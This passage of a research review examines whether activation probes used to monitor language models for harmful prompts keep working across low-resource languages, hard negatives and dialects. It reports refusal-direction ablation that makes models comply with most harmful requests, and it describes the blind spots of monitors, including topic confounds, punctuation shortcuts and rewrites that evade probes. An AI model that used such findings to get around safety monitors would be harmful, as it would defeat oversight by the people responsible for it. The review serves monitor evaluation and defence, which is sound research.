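A monitor needs only the classifier from this system, because it can raise an alarm whether or not the model refuses. The classifier flagged 85% of harmful prompts for Qwen, 91% for Gemma and 68% for Llama, while the unmodified models refused only 29%, 70% and 33%. An activation monitor could therefore catch many requests that the model would answer. However, the researchers chose the thresholds for steering, where a false alarm only changes how the model treats one prompt. They did not hold false alarms to 1% or less, as a monitor on ordinary traffic might have to.

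The gap between detection and refusal was even larger on IndoSafety. The classifier missed only about 5% of harmful prompts, but for 28% of prompts it raised an alarm and Qwen still did not refuse. For Llama, the share was 38%. On prompts about region-specific sensitivities, such as religious and ethnic tensions or separatism, these shares rose to 39% and 50%, although the classifier missed only 2 to 3% of those prompts. A translated dataset would not have revealed this, because its prompts reflect harms that English-speaking researchers had in mind.

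Detection was less reliable for some types of harm. In a separate test of the classifier on IndoSafety, most errors were on prompts involving privacy leaks, misleading information or excessive reliance on chatbots. These prompts tend to contain fewer obviously dangerous words than a request for help with a weapon, so their scores may be closer to those of harmless prompts.

### Refusal directions that work across languages

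The main reason to expect a shared harm signal came from Wang and colleagues' study of refusal in 14 languages. They calculated the refusal direction in much the same way as the harmfulness direction, but left out harmful prompts the model was unlikely to refuse and chose the layer and token position where removing the direction reduced refusals most.

Removing the English direction made the models comply with harmful requests in every language. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, and compliance usually approached or exceeded 90%. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of harmful prompts, removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%.

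This transfer is good evidence that refusals in different languages depend on similar activations. But removing a direction can only undo refusals that would otherwise have occurred, so the Yoruba result shows only that Gemma's existing refusals depended on the shared direction. It provides little evidence about the majority of Yoruba prompts, which Gemma was already answering and which are the most important for a monitor to catch.

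Wang and colleagues explain these unrefused prompts by weak separation between harmful and harmless activations. They measured it with the silhouette score. For one activation, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other activations in its own group and b is the average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

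English had the highest silhouette score in all three models with reported scores, but the other languages don't fit the explanation well. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, so harmful and harmless prompts were better separated in Yoruba. Yet the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same pattern, with Yoruba scoring 0.29 and German 0.24, and compliance of 74% in Yoruba and 13.5% in German. Gemma was the only one of the three where separation was weaker in Yoruba than in German.

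The silhouette score uses every dimension of the activation, but a probe only needs the groups to be separate along the direction it reads. Differences in topic, length and style increase the distances between harmful prompts even if they all have similar harmfulness scores. The silhouette score also wouldn't change if all Yoruba activations shifted by the same vector, but the harmful ones might then no longer reach the range where the model refuses. The findings of Aziz and colleagues fit such a shift better than a general lack of separation.

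Wang and colleagues found that the activations of unrefused harmful prompts lie between those of harmless prompts and those of refused harmful ones. They subtracted the average activation of refused harmful prompts from that of unrefused ones. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts made 20 to 70% of them succeed. Subtracting it from the activations of prompts that had succeeded made the model refuse nearly all of them. This again suggests that many failures occur because an activation doesn't lie far enough along a direction, not because the direction is missing.

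Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little web text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeats the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts before and after the English refusal direction was added.

| Language | Compliance, no intervention | Compliance, English direction added | Silhouette score |
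|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |

The English direction prevented about half of the harmful compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, a much smaller effect than in Belarusian. Removing a direction calculated from Bashkir prompts left English refusals almost intact and did not increase compliance in Bashkir. Removing directions calculated from Tajik prompts also had no measurable effect in Tajik, although the model already complied so often that there was little room for an increase.

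Part of the failure may come from reading the wrong layer. The experiment used layer 30 for every language, and at that layer the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. A probe at one fixed layer could therefore make a signal seem missing when it is stronger at another layer. The experiment tested only one model. It also relied on machine translations that the researcher checked using Russian, Turkish and Persian, so some of the difference may reflect poor translations, especially in Bashkir.

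### A narrower claim than the title

In the title of their study, Aziz and colleagues call low-resource safety failures "action failures, not representation failures". They submitted the first version on 31 May 2026 and kept the title in their 5 October revision, but the revised text is more cautious than the title. They conclude in the abstract only that "complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many failures", and they acknowledge in the conclusion that harmfulness scores can weaken as well as shift.

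The narrower claim fits the evidence better. A weakened signal is a partial failure of representation, even if the AUROC remains well above 0.5. The classifier's errors also account for nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures and about half of Llama's, so improving how the models act on the signal would not be enough. But Qwen often failed to refuse prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged, which supports the original title for that model. The October version still argues that a failure to act on the signal explains more of the gap than a missing signal does, but it limits this conclusion to the three models studied, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers note that frontier models may work differently.

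The signal may also disappear in some of the rarest languages. Using translated prompts, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that probes could detect harm in languages such as Hindi and Swahili but were close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. PolyRefuse also uses easy negatives, which can hide how much the signal weakens in low-resource languages, according to *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026).

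## Do harm probes hold up when harmless requests look harmful?

Harm probes often fail when harmless requests look harmful, even in English. A probe can rank harmful prompts above everyday requests almost perfectly and still confuse a request to deploy malware with a request to analyse it. One study found a much larger drop in performance in low-resource languages, but its design doesn't show whether the harm signal is weaker in those languages or whether probes trained on English fail to detect it.

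### Nine languages and two sets of harmless prompts

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained linear probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They ran the test twice on each of two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts each time. In the first run, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and the harmless prompts, or "easy negatives", came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

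The second run used hard negatives from *XSTest*, a test suite that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built to find models that refuse harmless requests because of alarming words. It has 250 safe English questions in ten groups of 25. The researchers minimally edited these questions to make 200 unsafe contrasts, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

The table shows AUROC for probes trained only on English. The English scores are cross-validated.

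| Language | Resource tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
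| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, Qwen's scores are at least 0.977 in every language. With hard negatives, they fall by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. Aya's scores fall by similar amounts (0.008, 0.019 and 0.251).

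If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the harmless requests that look harmful would catch about 97% of harmful prompts in French, 67% in Hindi, 30% in Swahili and 8% in Amharic. The Amharic probe on Qwen may be no better than guessing, because its 95% confidence interval, 0.496 to 0.601, includes 0.5. The Telugu interval, 0.67 to 0.90, is about twice as wide as expected for this number of prompts, and the paper doesn't explain why.

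Balani and Panda also describe XSTest incorrectly. They call the 200 contrasts safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, which would make all 450 prompts harmless and leave the probe nothing to detect. This is probably only a mistake in the description, because they label the 200 contrasts harmful and the other 250 prompts harmless, as in the original. The confusion may come from the XSTest code repository, where the types of the unsafe prompts start with "contrast_", which a reader could take to mean contrasting safe prompts.

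### Could bad translations explain the drop?

If a translation loses the difference between a safe question and its unsafe counterpart, no probe can recover it. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small model, the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. To check the translations, they translated them back into English and compared them with the original prompts using chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short character sequences two texts share.

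Languages with lower chrF had larger drops on Qwen (correlation −0.75), but this depends on Amharic, which had by far the lowest chrF. Without Amharic, the correlation is −0.46 and no longer significant. Three languages with almost the same chrF allow a more direct comparison.

| Language | chrF | Drop in AUROC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 |

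The researchers also calculated the correlation between resource tier and the drop after removing the linear effect of chrF from both. This partial correlation was 0.695 on Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.709 on Aya (p = 0.032). These p-values appear to be slightly too low, because they are based on seven degrees of freedom, while nine languages and one control leave only six. The corrected values are about 0.056 and 0.049, which makes the evidence borderline at the usual 0.05 threshold. The result doesn't depend on Amharic, since recalculating the Qwen correlation from the published scores without that language raises it to about 0.86.

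A bigger problem is that chrF can miss the errors that matter most here. If NLLB translates "kill time" word for word into Telugu, translating it back into English may produce "kill time" again and get a perfect score, even if the Telugu means something violent or nothing at all. Translation researchers know that such phrases are difficult, and *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has separate test categories for idioms and for words with several meanings. Changing a single word also barely affects chrF, but one word can be the only difference between a safe question in XSTest and its unsafe contrast.

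Translation could make hard negatives easier in some languages. For example, XSTest includes a question about where to buy a can of coke, which is difficult only because "coke" can also mean cocaine. *One Homonym per Translation* (2019) found that, in two language pairs, the unrelated meanings of an English homonym almost always translate to different words. A correct translation of the question should therefore remove its resemblance to a request for cocaine.

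A wrong translation could instead make a safe question look dangerous. This is more likely in some languages than others. In *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), annotators judged 13% of Google's translations of English figurative expressions wrong in French, 21% in Japanese and 40% in Hindi. Translation might therefore help the probe in French and hurt it in Telugu, and the difference would look like an effect of resource tier.

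However, wordplay alone is unlikely to explain the results. Only two of XSTest's ten groups, homonyms and figurative language, depend on it. The other groups include questions about killing weeds, building a weapon in Minecraft and the meaning of "armed robbery", where the alarming word should survive translation. Suppose that translation made all 50 wordplay questions look exactly as harmful as the unsafe prompts, and that the probe still had an AUROC of 0.99 on the other 200. The overall AUROC would be

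0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89,

which is well above the scores in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. Ordinary translation errors in the other groups could lower it further, and only native speakers could say how common those are.

### Does the tokenizer explain the drop?

A tokenizer learns from a body of text which character sequences to keep whole, so it usually splits words into more pieces in languages that are rare in that text. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt. If a sentence has five times as many tokens, the model has to combine many more fragments by the last token, and the harm signal there may be weaker.

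Balani and Panda measured fertility as the number of tokens in a translation per word of the English original. On Qwen, it ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with higher fertility tended to have larger drops, with correlations of 0.59 on Qwen (p = 0.093) and 0.72 on Aya (p = 0.029).

When the researchers controlled for fertility as well as chrF, the partial correlation between resource tier and the drop fell to 0.28 on Qwen (p = 0.465) and 0.42 on Aya (p = 0.261). Fertility wasn't significant either after they controlled for tier and chrF. Rare languages tend to have high fertility, and nine languages are too few to separate the two effects, so either or both could still matter.

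Results for individual languages also don't show clearly whether fertility explains the drops in AUROC. On Qwen, Hindi has slightly higher fertility than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Balani and Panda treat Hindi as an exception on both models, but on Aya its fertility is less than half that of Amharic, so its small drop there fits the fertility explanation. Telugu is a better counterexample because it has the highest fertility on both models but only about half of Amharic's drop.

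Hindi may have high fertility for reasons other than rarity. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer that split Nepali into many pieces however much Nepali text it was trained on, because an earlier step in the pipeline limited how the tokenizer could divide words. Hindi uses the same script, so a similar fault could give it high fertility even though it has far more text online than Nepali.

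A larger comparison suggests that rarity has an effect separate from that of tokenizer fertility. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured a direction associated with a model's assistant persona in 30 languages. In languages with higher fertility, this direction was shorter and less similar to the English one. After the researchers controlled for fertility, a language's share of Common Crawl still predicted both measures (p ≤ 0.002). The result may not carry over to a harm probe that reads the last token, because the study measured a persona rather than harmfulness and averaged activations over all tokens.

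Evidence is mixed on whether higher fertility (more tokens per word) lowers performance in general. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on five subjects and found that accuracy was lower in languages with higher fertility in all 50 comparisons, though the difference was significant in only 24. In that study too, languages with higher fertility tend to have less training data. Experiments that change the tokenizer and retrain the model are more informative, and *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reviews several in which fewer tokens did not reliably lead to better results.

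In one such experiment, *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lowered fertility in low-resource languages by an average of 0.32 tokens per word. Scores on tasks that included hate speech detection rose by only 0.07 points on average. But the change in fertility was much smaller than the gap between Telugu and French, so a larger change might have more effect.

Fertility is also an uncertain measure. Mandarin has the lowest fertility in Balani and Panda's study, but Chinese has the highest in *Beyond Fertility* (2025), which counts tokens per word even though written Chinese doesn't mark where words end. Fertility is a plausible cause of the drop, but nobody has shown that reducing it would improve a harm probe.

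### What else changed between the two runs

The two runs by Balani and Panda differ in the harmful prompts, the training examples and the layer, as well as in how surface form relates to meaning. Balani and Panda write that the last of these is the only difference.

The choice of harmful prompts matters because XSTest's safe questions are not always hard negatives. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions in 12 small models using English prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca. The directions separated XSTest's safe questions from three other collections of harmful prompts with average AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998, slightly better than the 0.961 to 0.992 for Alpaca's everyday instructions. XSTest's safe questions are evidently hard to distinguish from harmful prompts only when the two have similar wording. To isolate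 the effect of hard negatives, Balani and Panda would have had to keep the harmful prompts the same and change only the harmless ones.

The near-perfect scores in the easy run may also partly reflect punctuation. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts always end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts almost never do, so a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation before the experiment. Balani and Panda checked whether prompt length revealed which prompts were harmful, but they don't mention punctuation, and full stops usually remain after translation. This possibility supports the warning that easy negatives can make a probe look better than it is, but it also means that the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much of the harm signal is lost.

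In both runs, the probe's training data included the English originals of the prompts it was tested on in other languages. With 450 examples and 3,584 numbers per activation on Qwen, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels. The activations for a French translation are probably close to those for the English original, so the probe could classify the translation correctly by memorising the original's label. This would help less in Amharic, where translations may lie further from the originals. Part of the difference between languages might therefore reflect how close each translation's activations are to those of its original. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also scored 0.997 on English prompts left out of its training data.

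In each run, the researchers chose the layer with the best English score. On Qwen, this was layer 13 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones. On Aya, it was layer 3 for easy negatives and layer 20 for hard ones. In other studies, probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers, so using a later layer could by itself have lowered the scores in rare languages. The paper doesn't compare the two sets of negatives at the same layer.

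### Hard negatives in English

The strongest evidence that hard negatives are a general problem comes from English, where data is plentiful. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested harm probes on pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

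Schwarz took the mean-difference direction between 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of five models, and set the threshold so that 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts scored above it. The table shows results on 70 matched pairs, except for "Broad AUROC", which compares AdvBench prompts with XSTest's safe questions. The last column averages the miss and false-alarm rates after Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the matched pairs and tested it on the rest.

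| Model | Broad AUROC | AUROC on matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Average error with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 23% |

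At its original threshold, the Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests, so it was mostly detecting the topic. Balani and Panda quote lower AUROCs from this study, 0.590 to 0.690 for three model families, possibly from an earlier version of the paper.

Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one 83 to 93% of the time. But scores also vary by topic, so a harmless request about malware can score higher than a harmful request about a topic that sounds less dangerous. This is why the average error was still 23 to 33% even with a new threshold. Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests, but they caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

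The activations did contain the distinction. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs from three of the models, the probes' AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of training and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. However, classifiers trained the same way on only the words of the requests reached about 0.95. The pairs therefore still contained verbal clues, and the probes may have learned some of them.

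*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that probes rely on wording. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of a prompt and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions. When the harmless versions were paraphrased, the probes flagged only 0 to 17% of them, which suggests that the probes had learned to associate certain phrasings with harm.

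Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes flagged 40 to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, while Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2%. One possible reason is that Schwarz set the threshold using AdvBench prompts, which are commands and may score much higher than XSTest's short questions. Schwarz's probes still flagged most of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, so a low false-alarm rate on XSTest doesn't show that a monitor can handle harmless requests that look harmful.

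### Is only the threshold wrong?

Aziz and colleagues tested with easy negatives and concluded that the harm signal survives in low-resource languages. They also improved refusals, most clearly in Llama, by resetting the threshold. Balani and Panda argue that a weak signal can produce the same results. They are right that a high AUROC with easy negatives can't show that the signal is intact, since word counts or punctuation alone may produce one. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B on Swahili and Amharic, so the comparison is fairly direct.

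Even with hard negatives, AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 in Swahili and Telugu are still far above chance. But a new threshold can't fix weak separation, so the repair by Aziz and colleagues would probably work less well for people who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never trained a probe on any of those languages. A poor score could also mean that the model encodes harm along a different direction in those languages. For example, English-trained hallucination probes were close to chance on Bengali text about capital cities, yet probes trained on Bengali lost little accuracy on factual recall.

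Llorente-Saguer found the same thing within English. In Gemma 3, the harm direction in the chat version was 73 degrees away from the one in the base model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts when applied to the chat version. A direction fitted to the chat version caught 75.1%, so the signal was still there.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could test two probes on the same hard negatives, one trained on English and one on the language the hard negatives are written in.

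| What is wrong | English-trained probe | Probe trained on the language |
|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | High AUROC, and a new threshold restores recall | About the same AUROC |
| The direction | Low AUROC | High AUROC |
| The model's encoding of harm | Low AUROC | Low AUROC at every layer |

Native speakers should write the prompts in matched pairs, so that translation can't create or remove the resemblance between harmless and harmful requests. Researchers should keep the harmful prompts and the layer the same when they switch from easy to hard negatives. No test prompt, or translation of one, should appear in the training data.

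Some suitable material already exists. *HiXSTest* (2024) contains 25 hand-written pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in Hindi, but that is so few that an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.12. *LinguaSafe* (2025) contains natively sourced, translated and culturally adapted prompts in 12 languages, but researchers would still need to write matched harmless versions. A few hundred pairs each in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic would allow a direct comparison with the existing results.

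Researchers should also ask the model directly whether each prompt is harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that models answered this question correctly for 96.5 to 100% of English prompts from collections on which the probes often failed. If a model also answers correctly in Telugu, but probes trained on Telugu fail at every layer, then the model can identify harmful requests but doesn't represent harmfulness in a form that those probes can detect.

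## Do monitors miss more for some regions, dialects and groups of people?

Some probes are less accurate for particular regions or groups of patients, but a limited search found no study that compared a harm or hallucination monitor across regions, dialects or groups of users. Much of the related evidence concerns biases in the models themselves, which is a separate matter because a model can treat a group unfairly even if its monitor works equally well for everyone.

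### Local wording in four African languages

Translated prompts may miss the way people phrase requests in their own language. To separate the effect of language from that of local phrasing, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For the literal version, native speakers corrected Google Translate versions of English prompts. For the second, native speakers rewrote the corrected translations in more natural, local wording.

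For each language L, the researchers subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones, which gives a vector r_L. They did the same in English to get r_E, then calculated the retained component,

R = 100 × (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E).

R is the gap between harmful and safe prompts along the English direction, as a percentage of the gap in English. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average. The table shows R at layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

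| Language | Mistral, literal | Mistral, localised | Llama, literal | Llama, localised | Qwen, literal | Qwen, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −2.9% | −1.6% | −3.7% | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | 1.9% | −7.4% | −7.6% | −1.2% | 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | −7.7% | 27.3% | 27.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |

In 11 of the 12 combinations, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English signal. Localising the prompts lowered R in ten combinations, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points, so language seems to matter far more than local phrasing. But the experiment provides little evidence about harms that are specific to a region, because the localised prompts mostly ask for the same things as the English originals. Some differ from the literal version by a single word. For example, in a Swahili request for help with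 a fake bank account, the native speakers only replaced one word for "fake" with another.

Oppong and colleagues call r_E the refusal direction. If it measures refusal, a low R need not be a problem for a monitor, since a monitor can still detect harmfulness when the model fails to refuse. However, the formula is the same as for the harmfulness direction, and it has no step that selects prompts the model refused. We therefore can't tell from the name whether R measures refusal or harmfulness.

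If R measures harmfulness, the results conflict with earlier ones. English-trained probes on the same Qwen model worked almost perfectly in Swahili and Amharic with easy negatives, yet R is about −1% in both languages. The choice of safe prompts may explain the difference. Oppong and colleagues took the safe English prompts from a different dataset than the safe prompts in the African languages, so r_L also reflects any differences in topic and format between the datasets. Suppose the English gap is 10 points and harmful Swahili prompts score 8 points above translations of the safe English prompts. If the safe Swahili prompts from the other dataset also score 8 points above those translations, R will be zero even though most of the harm signal is intact.

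The negative values also suggest this, because a weakening signal would approach zero but would not put harmful prompts clearly below safe ones. Using the same safe prompts in every language would remove this problem.

The researchers also trained a probe on English prompts, and it separated harmful from safe English prompts almost perfectly. For the African languages, they report only the probe's average confidence on harmful prompts. Without the scores for safe prompts, a low average could mean either that the scores for harmful and safe prompts overlap or that all the scores are lower than in English.

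The models themselves rarely refused. On average, they gave a standard refusal phrase a probability of 1.05% after literal prompts and 1.15% after localised ones. Sometimes they may not have understood the request. Qwen answered one Twi prompt in French and said that the question seemed to be in Wolof. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* attributes similar failures to refuse in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa to a refusal mechanism that is present in the activations but isn't triggered.

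### Probes that locate places

The most direct evidence on regions comes from probes that predict a place's location. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) gave models the question "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation on the last token of the place's name, and tested them on a held-out 20% of the places.

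In Pythia, a family of open models, larger models had lower errors on every continent, but the gap between continents did not shrink significantly. In the version with 1 billion parameters, the probes did poorly in Oceania, South Asia and South America. The Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure of inequality, rose with model size, which can happen even when errors fall everywhere. For example, if the error falls from 10 to 2 on one continent and from 20 to 6 on another, the second continent's error goes from twice the first's to three times.

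Rarity in training data explains part of the pattern. Godey and colleagues counted country names in a sample of Pythia's training data and found that errors were lower in countries whose names appeared more often. The correlation was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model. A place's population did not predict the error.

Some of the rest could come from the probes' use of ridge regression, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the training examples. Places far from that average, perhaps including much of Oceania, would then have larger errors even if the model knew as much about them as about other places.

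A probe's results also depend on the examples used to train it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, left whole countries out of their probes' training examples. The probes still captured a missing country's relative position but not its absolute position. A developer could therefore mistake a gap in the probe's examples for a gap in the model's knowledge.

A location probe may also depend on how people write about a region. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, also sort places by country and region. In these vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt". None of this shows that a probe for harm or false answers would have the same regional gaps.

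### Little-known people and places

Models know less about some regions than others. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, models did worst on African and Asian topics and best on South American, North American and European ones. But South America was among the weak regions for location probes, so a region can be well covered for one task and poorly for another.

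A hallucination probe isn't necessarily less accurate on Africa just because the model makes more errors about it, since the probe may flag those errors. A monitor that relies on latents can also be limited by its dictionary, which may have no latent for a place, as with some London boroughs.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests probes that flag invented names and other entities in long answers, a task well suited to this question. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 on Llama 3.3 70B, and caught 62% and 70% of the hallucinations at a 10% false-alarm rate. These figures are for whole datasets. A limited search found no hallucination probe with results broken down by country or by how well known an entity is.

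An average over a whole dataset could hide a serious weakness. Suppose that half the answers are about famous people and 10% of those are false, while the other half are about obscure people and 60% of those are false. A probe that detected only whether a person was obscure would have an overall AUROC of

(6/7)(9/13) + ½[(6/7)(4/13) + (1/7)(9/13)] = 0.77.

The first term covers pairs in which the false answer is about an obscure person and the true one is about a famous person. The second covers pairs in which both people are obscure or both are famous. The probe would rank these pairs at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5 within each group, so a user could not use it to tell which claims about an obscure person were false.

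To test for this, researchers could sort people and places by country and by how often they appear in the training data, then ask the model the same kinds of question about each. They should measure AUROC within each group, as well as recall and false alarms at a single threshold. They should include enough true answers about obscure people and places, because a probe that detects obscurity would wrongly flag them.

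### Dialects

A model's activations differ clearly between standard American English and African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained linear probes to tell which dialect a reasoning problem was written in. The problems came in matched pairs, and the probes were at least 99% accurate in all nine models. When Yang split the text into single characters instead of the usual tokens, accuracy was still at least 86%, so the tokenizer alone doesn't explain the difference. The models also solved fewer problems when they were written in African American English, but this measures the models' performance rather than a monitor's.

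If dialect can be detected from a model's activations, a monitor's alarms could be biased by dialect, but they aren't necessarily. Dialect changes a linear harm probe's score only if it shifts activations along the probe's direction. Such a shift may cause more false alarms on harmless requests in the dialect, or push the scores of harmful ones below the threshold.

A limited search found no harm or hallucination probe tested separately on African American English or another regional dialect. The closest result is from Aziz and colleagues, who found a low miss rate on IndoSafety, which is partly in colloquial Indonesian. That result doesn't cover false alarms, the best-documented problem with dialects in text classifiers.

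Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review studies in which text classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier raised more false alarms for African American English at all but the most extreme thresholds. A probe reads activations instead of text, but it could inherit the same bias from its labels. In one of the studies that Sabadin and colleagues review, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect. A probe trained on biased labels would learn to reproduce them, and it could still have an excellent AUROC when measured against those same labels.

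Such a gap can look larger than it is when the test texts for each group also differ in other ways. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a hate-speech classifier built on the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. In sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the original 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. However, the groups still differed in how much hate speech the classifier missed after the sentences were matched.

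A good test would use the same harmful and harmless requests in a standard variety and a dialect, with native speakers checking that the meaning hasn't changed. Researchers would set the monitor's threshold on the standard variety, then report both missed harmful requests and false alarms for each variety. Sabadin and colleagues' comparison of text classifiers shows that reporting only false alarms can make a system seem to treat a language well even when it reads that language badly.

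Part of the data needed to test monitors on Arabic dialects already exists. *SalamahBench* (2026) has each prompt in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, but so far it has tested the safety of models' responses, not monitors. The share of unsafe responses from one Arabic model, ALLaM, to prompts about intellectual property rose from 22.9% in standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) adds safety examples labelled by dialect, including Algerian and Palestinian. For African American English, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) pairs real tweets with versions in standard English. The harmless pairs would be enough to measure how often monitors raise false alarms, but not how often they miss harm.

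### Groups of users

Probes can apparently detect a user's age, gender, education and social class from a conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B, using conversations in which language models played users with a given attribute. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with classifiers that used only the wording of the conversations.

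| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The probes may have learned only the words that a language model uses when it plays a teenager or a wealthy person. Real people who don't write like the stereotype could be much harder to classify. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained similar probes and added one for race, using 442 to 1,282 user introductions per attribute. A limited search found no results showing whether these probes are less accurate for, say, older users than for younger ones.

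Such results also wouldn't show whether a harm monitor is fair. To test that, researchers would need to compare missed harm and false alarms between groups, using real requests from users who had reported their own age, gender or background. They would need about 2,300 harmless requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 0.05 significance level.

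### Groups of patients

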